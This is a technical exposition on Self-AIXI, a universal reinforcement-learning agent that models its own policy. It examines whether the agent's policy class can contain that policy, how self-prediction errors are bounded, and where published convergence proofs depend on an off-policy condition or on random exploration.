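# Can an Agent's Policy Class Contain the Agent's Own Policy?

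## What does a self-predictive agent assume about itself?

A self-predictive agent learns statistical models of its own behaviour and of the world, and uses both to choose its actions. It belongs to the theory of universal agents, the study of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it does not know. The agent starts with a list of candidate rules of behaviour, called the policy class, and uses its past actions to infer which ones fit its behaviour. Proofs that the agent learns to act well usually assume that the rule it actually follows is on the list. But that rule depends on the list, and may be harder to compute than any rule on the list.

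Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known universal agent, in 2000. AIXI models the world but not itself. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined a counterpart, Self-AIXI, that models both. They were motivated by game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search ahead for good moves, then train a network to predict the moves that the search found. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with prediction of its own actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier overview of AIXI, had already suggested treating the agent's actions, like its percepts, as random variables under a universal prior.

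### Histories, policies and values

At each step, the agent outputs an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Actions and percepts come from finite sets. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and outgoing data, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor.

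The history h is the finite record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) for each next action after every history. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e | ha) for each next percept, where ha is h followed by the action a. The true environment is μ. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of any history, which is the product of π's probability for each action and ν's probability for each percept. The next percept may depend on the entire past, whereas in most textbook reinforcement learning it depends only on the current state and action. The environment may also contain traps from which no later action can recover.

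The agent wants reward, and sooner counts for more than later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V^π_ν(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | h ],

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and E is the expectation when π acts in ν. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The action value Q^π_ν(h, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a now and follows π from then on.

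### The world-model and the self-model

The agent does not know μ. It has a countable environment class M and gives each member ν a positive prior weight w(ν). Its world-model is the mixture environment ξ, the weighted average of the members' predictions. After each percept, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that gave that percept a high probability:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | ha),

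w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha).

Self-AIXI applies the same construction to itself. It has a countable policy class P with positive prior weights ω(π), and its self-model is the mixture policy ζ:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h),

ω(π | hae) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

As an example of the update, suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and gives equal weight to two candidate policies. "Mostly left" plays left with probability 0.9 whatever the history, and "coin" plays left with probability 0.5. The agent then observes itself playing left, left, right.

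| Step | Action taken | ζ's forecast of that action | Weight on "mostly left" afterwards | Weight on "coin" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | left | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| 2 | left | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.236 |
| 3 | right | 0.194 | 0.393 | 0.607 |

In the first step the forecast of left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the weight on "mostly left" becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.643. The two lefts raise this weight, but the single right, which has a probability of only 0.1 under "mostly left", brings it down to 0.393, below its initial 0.5. For the fourth step ζ therefore forecasts left with probability 0.393 × 0.9 + 0.607 × 0.5 = 0.657.

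Multiplying the three forecasts gives 0.103, the probability that ζ assigned to the whole run. This equals the prior-weighted average of the candidates' probabilities for the run, 0.081 and 0.125. So the probability the mixture assigns to any run of actions is at least each candidate's prior weight times that candidate's probability for the run, a property called dominance.

Self-AIXI keeps its model of policies separate from its model of environments. A percept alone never shifts weight among the policies, and an action alone never shifts weight among the environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one joint model of actions and percepts, under which an agent's own action can be evidence about the world.

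### Planning one's actions and forecasting them

To judge an action now, an agent has to suppose something about what it will do later. AIXI supposes that it will do whatever is best. It picks the action with the highest optimal value under ξ, and that value satisfies

Q^opt_ξ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | ha) [ (1 − γ) r + γ max_b Q^opt_ξ(hae, b) ],

where b ranges over the actions at the following step. Unrolled, the formula alternates between averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions, all the way to the horizon. In the strict sense the name AIXI belongs to one very large environment class with a prior that favours simple environments, but Catt and colleagues use it for the optimal policy under any mixture ξ.

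AIXI needs no self-model because its plan already specifies what it will do. Leike notes that the agent does not change its plan for a history when it reaches that history, provided that its discounting is consistent over time.

Self-AIXI puts a forecast where AIXI has a maximum:

Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | ha) [ (1 − γ) r + γ Σ_b ζ(b | hae) Q^ζ_ξ(hae, b) ],

π_S(h) = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a).

For each action available now, the agent uses its world-model to predict the next percept, its self-model to predict its own next action, and so on without end. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. The agent optimizes only its present action and relies on the self-model's predictions for all later ones. The self-model learns from each action as the agent takes it.

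The difference can change a decision. Suppose the agent that has just played left, left, right knows its environment, only two steps with any reward remain, and discounting over them is negligible. Playing left now gives a reward of 0.6 and nothing afterwards. Playing right now gives no reward, but at the next step left will give 1 and right will give 0.

AIXI plays right, which is worth 1 because it will play left next. Self-AIXI first updates its self-model as if it had played right. This lowers the weight on "mostly left" to 0.115 and gives left a probability of 0.546 at the next step. Self-AIXI therefore values right at 0.546 and chooses the alternative, which is worth 0.6. But after playing right, it would certainly have played left, because it always takes the action with the highest value. It loses 0.4 because neither candidate in its class behaves the way it does.

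The agent's choice also depends on the hypothetical update. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that one equation in Catt and colleagues' paper uses the candidates' weights from before the latest action. With those weights, the forecast of left would stay at 0.657 and the agent would play right. Wyeth and colleagues think this is probably not the intended definition, since it conflicts with the rest of that paper. The formula above updates on every action, as theirs does.

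### How hard is a policy to compute?

A policy class often consists of all policies up to some level of computational difficulty, so whether it includes the agent's own policy can depend on how hard that policy is to compute. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels of difficulty for functions, each including the ones before it.

- *Computable*: a program returns the exact value and halts. The policy "left with probability 9/10" is an example.
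- *Estimable*: a program takes a desired precision and returns a value within it. "Left with probability 1/√2" qualifies, although no program can print all the digits. Many papers call this level computable as well.
- *Lower semicomputable*: a program produces ever better lower bounds that converge to the value, with no indication of how far there is to go. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits prints something that starts with a given string. Running more programs for longer only adds to the total.
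- *Limit-computable*: a program produces guesses that converge to the value but may rise and fall on the way, with no known error. An example is the prediction of the next symbol from Solomonoff's prior, which is a ratio of two such rising totals.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which gives an answer whenever it is stopped. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but one does not know how long that is.

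Programs that never halt cause a further complication. Suppose a program prints 0 with probability 1/2, prints 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. Its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 3/4. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for this shortfall by requiring only that a string's probability be at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. Solomonoff's prior is a semimeasure but not a proper probability measure. An agent whose policy had such a shortfall would sometimes produce no action, so Wyeth and colleagues require policies to be proper measures.

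Catt and colleagues remark that averaging over a large class may also produce a mixture that is harder to compute than any of its members.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Self-AIXI computes its policy π_S from ζ, which is an average over P. To prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, Catt and colleagues assume that π_S is itself a member of P. This condition is known as a grain of truth, and the question is whether a reasonably rich class P can meet it, given the circularity. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, need a similar condition for AIQI, an agent that forecasts its own future reward rather than its actions. The class of forecasters has to contain the correct forecast for a policy that itself depends on the forecasters.

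Three different statements go by similar names:

1. **The class contains the agent's policy:** π_S is in P.
2. **The mixture dominates the agent's policy:** for some fixed c > 0, ζ gives every finite run of actions, whatever the percepts, at least c times the probability that π_S gives it.
3. **The class contains its own mixture:** ζ is in P.

The first claim implies the second, with c equal to the prior weight of π_S, by the arithmetic of the worked update. Small counterexamples rule out every other implication from one single claim to another. In each counterexample, the agent knows its environment, so only the self-model matters.

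If a class's only member is a fair coin that chooses between left and right, the mixture is the coin itself, so the class contains its own mixture. But in a world where left always gives reward 1 and right gives reward 0, Self-AIXI plays left forever, and that policy is not in the class. The mixture doesn't dominate that policy either, because the coin gives a run of t lefts probability 2⁻ᵗ, which eventually falls below any fixed c > 0.

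If the policy "always left" is added to that class, with equal weights, Self-AIXI still plays left after every history, because left gives a reward now and never lowers the agent's estimate of how likely it is to play left later. Its policy is now in the class, but the mixture is not, because the mixture plays left first with probability 3/4 and neither member does.

The mixture can dominate the agent's policy even if the class does not contain that policy, but an example needs a slightly richer world. Left is rewarded on the first step. The first percept then shows a green or a red lamp with equal chance, and from the second step on, left is rewarded under green and right under red. The class has three members of equal weight: "always left", "left once and then always right", and the fair coin. Self-AIXI plays left once and then follows the lamp. No member of the class does this, but whichever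 lamp comes on, one of the two deterministic members makes exactly the agent's moves. The mixture therefore always gives the agent's sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/3, so the self-model will learn to predict the agent.

Even the original paper blurs this distinction. Catt and colleagues state their assumption as π_S ∈ P, which is the first claim, but then explain in a parenthesis that it means the mixture policy is in the class, which is the third. Wyeth and colleagues are more careful. They define Self-AIXI for any dominant member ζ of the class, whether or not ζ is a Bayesian average, and note that such averages do not always belong to the class they average over.

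Catt and colleagues gave no example of a policy class that satisfies their assumption. The open directions they listed include finding non-trivial classes that contain π_S and replacing the assumption with something else.

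## What does the agent gain if its own policy is in the class?

Suppose the policy class P contains Self-AIXI's own policy π_S, leaving aside for now whether a rich class can. The agent will then learn to predict its own actions, with a finite total expected prediction error over all time, but it may still act badly. To prove that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI, Catt and colleagues needed a second assumption, about actions the agent does not take. Kim and Lee later removed that assumption by making the agent explore at random.

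### From prior weight to accurate forecasts

For any history, let π_S(a₁…a_t) be the product of the probabilities that π_S gives to the first t actions, each given everything before it. Let ζ(a₁…a_t) be the same product for the self-model. Since π_S is in the class, the mixture dominates it:

ζ(a₁…a_t) ≥ ω(π_S) · π_S(a₁…a_t).

The probability of a whole history also includes the environment's probabilities for the percepts. These factors are the same on both sides of the inequality, so it also holds for whole histories, in any environment.

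Dominance on finite histories implies that the agent's real policy π_S is absolutely continuous with respect to the self-model ζ, meaning that any event with probability zero under ζ also has probability zero under π_S. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite history, such as "the agent plays right infinitely often". If ζ gives such an event probability zero, then for any δ > 0 there is a collection of finite histories that covers the event and has total probability below δ under ζ. By dominance, the same collection has total probability at most δ/ω(π_S) under π_S. This bound goes to zero as δ does, so the event has probability zero under π_S.

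David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for merging. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, states that, with probability 1, the total variation distance between the two conditional forecasts of the entire future path goes to zero. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. So the agent eventually forecasts well both its next action and whether it will ever play right again. (The lecture uses "dominates" for absolute continuity alone, which is weaker than dominance as defined above.) Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* also considers a weaker kind of merging, in which the forecasts need to agree only about the near future.

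### A limit on total prediction error

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no speed. The prior weight supplies something close to one, because it limits the total error. Rearranging the dominance inequality and taking logarithms gives

ln [ π_S(a₁…a_t) / ζ(a₁…a_t) ] ≤ ln (1/ω(π_S)).

Both products have one factor per step, so the left side is a sum with one term per step. Averaged over the agent's choice of action after a history h, such a term becomes

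d(h) = Σ_a π_S(a | h) ln [ π_S(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of forecasting error. It is zero if the self-model gives exactly the right probabilities and positive otherwise. Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the histories before the first, second and third actions. Averaging over the histories that the agent generates then gives

E[ d(h₁) + d(h₂) + d(h₃) + … ] ≤ ln (1/ω(π_S)).

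The right side does not depend on t, so the bound holds over all time. If the agent's own policy has a prior weight of 1/1000, the total expected error is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the weight is one in a million, the bound doubles to about 13.8 nats.

For an agent that never randomizes, the bound holds on every run, not only on average. Each time the self-model gives the agent's actual action a probability of one half or less, at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the bound is used up. With a weight of 1/1000, this can happen at most nine times, however long the agent runs.

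The bound also implies merging directly. Since the infinite sum of errors is finite, the part beyond step t shrinks to zero as t grows. That remainder is the expected divergence between the two forecasts of the whole future from step t on. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the expected distance between the agent's future and the self-model's forecast of it also goes to zero. Catt and colleagues prove this as Lemma 14, using the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

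### Prediction requires less than membership

The lamp example in the previous section showed that a mixture can dominate a policy outside the class. Merging can happen even without dominance. Take an environment where the reward never depends on the actions, so that all actions tie and Self-AIXI may break the ties in any way. Suppose it plays right once and left at every other step. If it has not played right before step n, it does so at step n with probability 1/(n + 1). The class contains the policies "right at step n, otherwise left" for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...

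The agent plays its one right on step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), while the mixture gives that run a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 these are about 0.0024 and 0.000001. The ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as n increases, so the mixture does not dominate the agent's policy. But absolute continuity holds, because the agent is certain to play right eventually and the mixture gives a positive probability to each step on which that could happen. After the agent plays right, the self-model correctly predicts left on every later step.

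However, the total expected error is infinite, because a run in which the right comes at step n has a total error of roughly 0.69n nats, and n has no finite average here. So absolute continuity guarantees merging, while dominance also guarantees a finite total error. Membership is sufficient for both but not necessary for either.

Wyeth and colleagues make a similar distinction for players who predict one another. Their basic grain of truth property requires the true environment, which includes the other players, to be absolutely continuous with respect to a player's beliefs, meaning that any event the player gives probability zero must also have probability zero in the true environment. Their strong version requires the true environment to be one of the player's hypotheses. They note that the strong version also caps the ratio of true to forecast probability at 1 divided by the prior weight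 on that hypothesis. They use the basic version for a known repeated game and a form of the strong version when the players do not know the game.

### Why accurate self-prediction might lead to good actions

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's by comparing four values after a history h, all calculated with the world-model ξ:

V^ζ(h) ≤ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) ≤ V^{π_S}(h) ≤ V^opt(h).

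V^ζ(h) is the value of acting as the self-model predicts from now on. The next value is the value of taking the best action now and acting as the self-model predicts afterwards. V^{π_S}(h) is the value of Self-AIXI's actual policy, and V^opt(h) is the value of AIXI's policy.

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The second follows from the standard policy-improvement argument. After its first action, Self-AIXI keeps taking the action with the highest value at each step, in place of the actions ζ predicts, and none of these replacements can lower the value.

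Catt and colleagues write the second relation as an identity in their proof of Theorem 16, but the identity does not always hold. Suppose the reward for playing left now is 0.5 instead of 0.6 for the agent from the previous section that had played left, left, right. The agent values right at 0.546, so it plays right. At the next step it plays left for certain and receives 1. The policy was therefore worth 1, although the best one-step value was 0.546.

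The proof survives if the inequality replaces the identity. Let D(h) be the total variation distance between the futures that π_S and ζ would generate in ξ. A value is an expected number between 0 and 1, so two policies' values cannot differ by more than the distance between their futures. Hence

0 ≤ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) − V^ζ(h) ≤ V^{π_S}(h) − V^ζ(h) ≤ D(h).

This is the only step that uses membership. If π_S is in P, the expected value of D(h) goes to zero along the agent's own histories, and so does the gap on the left. In the long run, then, the agent can gain almost nothing by departing from its self-model for a single step. The argument uses only merging, so absolute continuity would suffice in place of membership.

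An agent that cannot gain from changing one action might still gain from changing several. Let G(h) = V^opt(h) − V^ζ(h) be the full gap to the optimum. Comparing the best first actions under the two values gives

G(h) ≤ [ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) − V^ζ(h) ] + γ · max_a Σ_e ξ(e | ha) G(hae).

The bracket is the one-step gap, which vanishes. The last term is the gap one step later, after the action that makes that gap largest. The agent may never take this action, in which case merging doesn't imply anything about how good the self-model's forecasts are after it.

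Catt and colleagues close this hole by assumption. They call a policy *sensible off-policy* if, from some time on,

E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e | ha) G(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ G(h′) ], with 1 + α < 1/γ,

where h′ is the history that the agent actually reaches at the next step. On average, the gap after the worst possible action may be only slightly larger than the gap after the agent's own action. For γ = 0.9 the allowance is just over 11 per cent, and for γ = 0.99 it is about 1 per cent, so the condition gets stricter as the agent becomes more patient.

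The rest is short. Suppose the expected one-step gap stays below β from some time on, and let g be the largest expected full gap from then on. The two formulas together give g ≤ β + γ(1 + α)g, and so

g ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the full gap is at most about 18 times the one-step gap. As β goes to zero, g also goes to zero. Since V^{π_S} lies between V^ζ and V^opt, Self-AIXI's value then converges to AIXI's.

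The original argument has a second slip. Catt and colleagues state their Lemma 15 for a single policy, which both generates the histories and has its value measured, but they apply it to ζ's values on π_S's histories. This can also be repaired, because the derivation above works for the pair, but the off-policy condition must then hold for the pair too.

So far the expectation is over histories that the world-model ξ generates. If the true environment μ is in the environment class M, then ξ gives every history at least w(μ) times its true probability, so the expected gap under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the expected gap under ξ. This is Theorem 18, the paper's main result. Its values are still calculated with ξ, so it shows only that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI by the agent's own estimate. To extend the result to rewards in the true environment, Catt and colleagues also assume that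 ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over. This assumption too concerns actions that Self-AIXI may never take.

### An agent that predicts itself perfectly and acts badly

A small example shows how much the off-policy condition matters. The agent knows its environment and chooses between R and L. R gives a reward of 0.6. L gives no reward itself but leads to a second choice, where g gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. Discounting is negligible. The policy class has two members, each with prior weight 1/2: the agent's own policy and a policy that always chooses uniformly at random.

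If the agent reaches the second choice, it will take g. The best plan is L and then g. But Self-AIXI values L using its forecast of g, the probability it assigns to taking g after L, which depends on what it infers about its policy from having played L. Let p be the probability that the agent's own policy plays L. After L, Bayes' rule gives that policy a weight of p/(p + 1/2), and the forecast of g is (p + 1/4)/(p + 1/2). A value of p is self-consistent if an agent with this forecast would play L with probability p.

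| Probability of L in the agent's policy | Weight on that policy after L | Forecast of g, and so the value of L | Preferred first action | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | L | yes |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | L | no |
| 1/8 | 0.200 | 0.600 | either | yes |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | R | yes |

Three policies are self-consistent: always playing L, always playing R, and playing L with probability 1/8. The agent that always plays R would certainly take g if it played L. But since its own policy never plays L, it treats an L as proof that it is following the random policy, which takes g only half the time. It therefore values L at 0.5 and plays R, as its self-model predicts.

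A higher prior weight does not help, because as long as the random policy has any weight, playing L still rules out the policy that never plays L, and the value of L is still 0.5. Experience does not help either. If the agent faces the same choice every round, its self-model soon correctly predicts R with near certainty, but the agent still gives up 0.4 each round. The full gap remains even though the one-step gap vanishes, so by the argument above the off-policy condition must fail here.

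The result changes if the agent doesn't update its self-model on the action it is considering. The weights then stay at 1/2 each, so L is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75 whatever the agent's policy does at the first choice, and only "always L" is self-consistent.

This calculation follows equation 3 in Catt and colleagues' paper, including the coefficients that Wyeth and colleagues consider a mistake. Wyeth and colleagues remark that these coefficients would make Self-AIXI judge its next action as a causal decision theorist does, whereas the intended definition makes it an evidential one. An evidential decision theorist treats its own action as evidence, here about which policy it is following, while a causal decision theorist considers only what the action causes. Playing L does not cause the agent to follow a random policy.

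The causal version does better in this example, but the proof still fails. Suppose a world pays 1 if the agent's first two moves match and 0 otherwise, and the class contains "always left" and "always right" with equal weight. The mixture earns 1 for certain, because the policy that makes the first move also makes the second. Without the update, each first move is valued as if a policy picked at random from the two will make the second, so each is worth only 0.5. The best one-step value is then below V^ζ, and the first inequality in the chain fails. In the L/R example, the causal version's choice also depends on the prior weight of the agent's own policy. If that weight were below 0.2, L would be worth less than 0.6 and the agent would play R.

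### Is the off-policy condition plausible?

Catt and colleagues conjectured that π_S satisfies the condition except in some exotic environment classes. Wyeth and colleagues call it "a technical and slightly unnatural condition" and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a counterexample much like the L/R choice. The agent can play up or down. As long as it has only ever played up, each up gives a reward of R. If it switches to down, it gets no reward for one step, then 1 per step for as long as it keeps playing down. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.85, staying with up is worth 0.85 and switching for good is worth 0.9, so AIXI switches. Self-AIXI expects that after one down it will go back to up, which by then gives no reward, so it values down at no more than about γ² = 0.81 and plays up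 forever.

This expectation comes from the prior. Meulemans and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions on some universal computer. They choose the computer so that programs for "always up" and for the true environment take almost all the weight, and so that the self-model keeps predicting up even after a down. The environment is computable and the grain of truth holds, yet the agent's value stays at R while AIXI's tends to 1. They extend the result to agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction. They credit Wyeth with independently pointing to the same failure, though without a rigorous proof.

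This counterexample uses the ordinary policy and environment classes, which contain everything that programs of a certain kind can produce. So the conjecture is false as Catt and colleagues worded it. However, the universal computer behind the prior is contrived, and the theorem shows only that some such computer exists. The condition may still hold for more natural priors, but there is no proof that it does.

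### Random exploration in place of the off-policy condition

Kim and Lee change the agent instead. Their version of Self-AIXI takes the action of highest estimated value with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks uniformly from all the actions, so each of the |A| actions has a probability of at least τ/|A| after every history.

This gives every action some chance of being played, which prevents the agent from being badly wrong about the consequences of an action that it never takes. In the L/R example, let τ = 0.01 and suppose that the agent cares only about the current round. An agent that favours R still plays L with probability 0.005, so playing L no longer shows for certain that it is following the random policy, and only multiplies the odds of that policy relative to its own by 100. Each R nearly doubles the odds in favour of its own policy. After playing R in the first five rounds,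 the agent forecasts g after L with probability 0.62, even if it assumes that it will keep favouring R. That is more than the 0.6 it gets from R, so from the sixth round on, favouring R is no longer self-consistent and the agent switches to L.

The general proof unrolls the recursion for the full gap over L steps (L here is a number, not the action):

full gap ≤ γ^L + Σ γ^l · (expected one-step gap l steps ahead), for l from 0 to L − 1.

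The steps ahead follow whichever actions make the gap largest, and Catt and colleagues needed their condition for these actions. The exploring agent takes any particular sequence of l + 1 actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^(l+1), so a bad forecast after such a sequence would raise the agent's overall forecasting error. If that error is below β, the error in the estimated action values along the sequence is below 2β · (|A|/τ)^(l+1).

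Merging drives β to zero while L and τ stay fixed, so these errors vanish in the limit. L is arbitrary, so γ^L can be made as small as desired. The remaining loss comes from exploration, and the proof bounds it by 2τ in each one-step gap. Summing these losses with discounting gives a final gap of at most 2τ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.2 with an exploration rate of 1 per cent and at most 0.02 with a rate of 0.1 per cent. For γ = 0.99 and a rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because values never exceed 1.

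The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. With two actions and τ = 0.01, the factor |A|/τ is 200, so looking three steps ahead multiplies the forecasting error by 200³, or 8 million. The self-model must be extremely accurate before the bound is useful, and merging doesn't guarantee that accuracy by any particular time.

Kim and Lee prove more than Catt and colleagues did in one respect. With probability 1, their agent's value comes close to the best that any policy could achieve in the true environment, not just to AIXI's value as the world-model estimates it. Exploration corrects the world-model along with the self-model. AIXI has no such guarantee. Kim and Lee cite an earlier result that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can reliably come closer than 1/4 to the optimal value in this sense.

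But exploration can also be dangerous. The gap compares the agent with the best policy from its current history onwards. If a random action puts the agent in a trap that no policy can escape, the best achievable value also falls, and the gap may be zero. An agent that explores at a constant rate forever will eventually fall into any trap that stays within reach of a single action. Catt and colleagues deliberately aimed for a weaker kind of optimality, and cite a proof that agents meeting certain stronger standards are certain to die.

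Kim and Lee's result still requires the agent's own policy to be in P. Their merging lemma holds for a policy in P and an environment in M, and they apply it to the exploring agent's own policy. Random exploration makes that policy easier to learn from, but the policy still depends on ζ, and therefore on the class that has to contain it.

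## Can the agent's policy simply be added to the class?

Catt and colleagues suggest that a class lacking an element it needs can easily be fixed by adding the element and giving it some prior weight. This always works for a mixture. It is harder for the agent's own policy, because the agent computes that policy from the class, and the addition changes the class. For Self-AIXI itself, one addition is enough under fairly mild conditions. For an agent that explores at random, repeated replacement can cycle, although a fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable policy exists.

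### Adding a mixture

Suppose that the world-model ξ is not in the environment class M. Add it with weight w₀, and multiply all the other weights by 1 − w₀. For any run of percepts, given the actions, the new mixture ξ′ then satisfies

ξ′(e₁…e_t) = w₀ ξ(e₁…e_t) + (1 − w₀) Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e₁…e_t) = w₀ ξ(e₁…e_t) + (1 − w₀) ξ(e₁…e_t) = ξ(e₁…e_t).

The mixture is now a member of its own class, and its predictions stay the same, so AIXI's policy does too. The mixture's weight stays at w₀ because it never predicts a percept better or worse than the class as a whole. Some classes already contain their mixture. Catt and colleagues mention one that consists of all measures of logarithmic complexity.

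The same algebra puts the self-model ζ into the policy class P, but that does not help the agent predict itself, as the earlier fair-coin example showed.

Catt and colleagues write that the same logic applies to policies, and add in the same sentence that π_S needs to be in P. For π_S, however, the terms no longer cancel:

ζ′(a₁…a_t) = w π_S(a₁…a_t) + (1 − w) ζ(a₁…a_t).

This equals ζ only if π_S and ζ already agree. Otherwise the forecasts of later actions change, so the values of present actions change, and the agent may prefer a different action from the one π_S takes.

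Adding the true environment μ to M also changes the mixture, but there it does no harm, because μ stays the same whatever the agent believes. Meulemans and colleagues point out this asymmetry: the true environment does not depend on the agent's prior, whereas the policy of a Bayesian planner is a function of its prior. (If the environment contains other agents that model this one, it can react to the change as well.)

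### An addition that changes the choice

In the L/R choice from the previous section, R yields 0.6, and L yields 1 only if the agent takes g at the second choice. This time the class starts with only the random policy, so L is worth 0.5 and the agent plays R. Its full policy is to play R, but to take g if it reaches the second choice.

We now add this policy to the class with weight 1/2. The result depends on whether the agent updates its self-model on the action it is considering. If it doesn't, L is now worth 0.75 and the agent switches to L. The added policy plays R, so it is no longer the agent's policy. If we replace it with "L, then g", L is still worth 0.75 and the agent still plays L, so the class contains the agent's policy.

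The first attempt succeeds under the definition used here, which includes the update. Playing L would rule out the added policy, so L is still worth 0.5 and the agent still plays R.

Even with the update, an agent that breaks ties at random can change its policy once that policy is added to the class. Suppose the reward for R is lowered to 0.5, so that L and R tie under the original class, and the agent chooses between them with a fair coin. Its policy is now "L or R with equal chance, then g after L". If this policy joins the class with weight 1/2, playing L leaves that weight unchanged, because the new policy is as likely to play L as the original class is. L is then worth 0.75 again, so the agent plays L every time.

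### Why one addition is usually enough for Self-AIXI

The R example generalizes. The following is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the papers discussed here. Let ζ₀ be the mixture over the original class, and suppose it gives every action a positive probability after every history. Let π_S be a deterministic Self-AIXI policy computed from ζ₀, and let ζ₁ be the mixture after π_S joins with weight w. If u is the weight on π_S after history h and action a, then

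Q^ζ₁(h, a) = u · Q^{π_S}(h, a) + (1 − u) · Q^ζ₀(h, a).

If a, or any earlier action in h, differs from what π_S would have done, then u = 0 and the value of a doesn't change. If every action so far, including a, matches π_S, then u is positive. By the policy-improvement argument, following π_S from then on is worth at least as much as following ζ₀, so the value of a rises or stays the same.

So the addition can raise the value of the action that π_S already takes, but it does not change the values of the alternatives. The agent's choice therefore remains the best after every history. Ties do not change the choice as long as the agent breaks them by a fixed order of preference, since the addition can remove actions from a tie but cannot bring in new ones.

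How accurately the agent can predict itself then depends on the weight. With w = 1/2, the total prediction error is at most ln 2, so there is at most one step in the agent's lifetime at which the self-model gives the agent's actual action a probability of one half or less.

Adding the policy to the class does not change the agent's behaviour. The agent forecasts its actions better but gets no more reward from them. In the L/R example, the resulting agent always plays R, which is the worst of the self-consistent policies found earlier. The condition π_S ∈ P is therefore easy to satisfy for one agent with one prior, but satisfying it does not ensure good behaviour, which depends on the off-policy condition or on exploration.

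### A loop that never closes

Exploration breaks the derivation in two places. An exploring policy gives every action some probability, so no action can rule it out. And because it sometimes takes suboptimal actions to explore, following it can have lower value than following the original mixture.

Suppose an agent explores at rate τ = 0.2, so with two actions it plays the one it favours with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Let R give a reward of 0.95, and let the original class contain only a careful policy, which plays L or R with equal probability and always takes g after L. Under that class L is worth 1, so the agent favours L. The agent's own policy is then added to the class with weight 1/2. This policy takes g after L with probability 0.9, so the value of L falls as the probability that the agent is following its own policy rises.

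| Probability of L in the added policy | Weight on it after L | Value of L | Action the agent favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (favours L) | 0.643 | 0.936 | R |
| 0.5 (favours each half the time) | 0.500 | 0.950 | either |
| 0.1 (favours R) | 0.167 | 0.983 | L |

If the added policy favours L, the agent favours R. If that policy is then replaced with one that favours R, the agent favours L again, so the replacements alternate forever. The only added policy that matches the agent's own is the one in the middle row, which chooses its favourite by flipping a fair coin.

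Keeping the old policies instead of replacing them happens to work here. If we add the policy that favours R with weight 1/2 and reduce the two existing members to 1/4 each, L is worth 0.931 and the agent favours R, as the newest member does. This is easy because only two favourites are possible at the first choice. In an unending interaction, there are uncountably many rules for choosing a favourite after each history, and a countable class cannot contain them all.

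Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar loop between two agents that plan against each other. Each has a class of candidate policies for the other. Suppose the first agent's optimal policy is not among the second agent's candidates. Adding it, "a seemingly simple fix", changes the second agent's world-model, and so perhaps its optimal policy. That new policy may be missing from the first agent's candidates, and adding it there may change the first agent's policy in turn, and so on. They conclude that the classes have to be a fixed point, meaning that they already contain the optimal agents defined over them.

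The derivation for a single agent doesn't resolve this loop. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to its own class can only make its current choice look better, whereas an opponent whose class gains a player's policy may become better at beating that player. For example, if one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, a predictable choice by either player gives the other an advantage, so the predictable player has a reason to change.

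### Classes that are too small or too large

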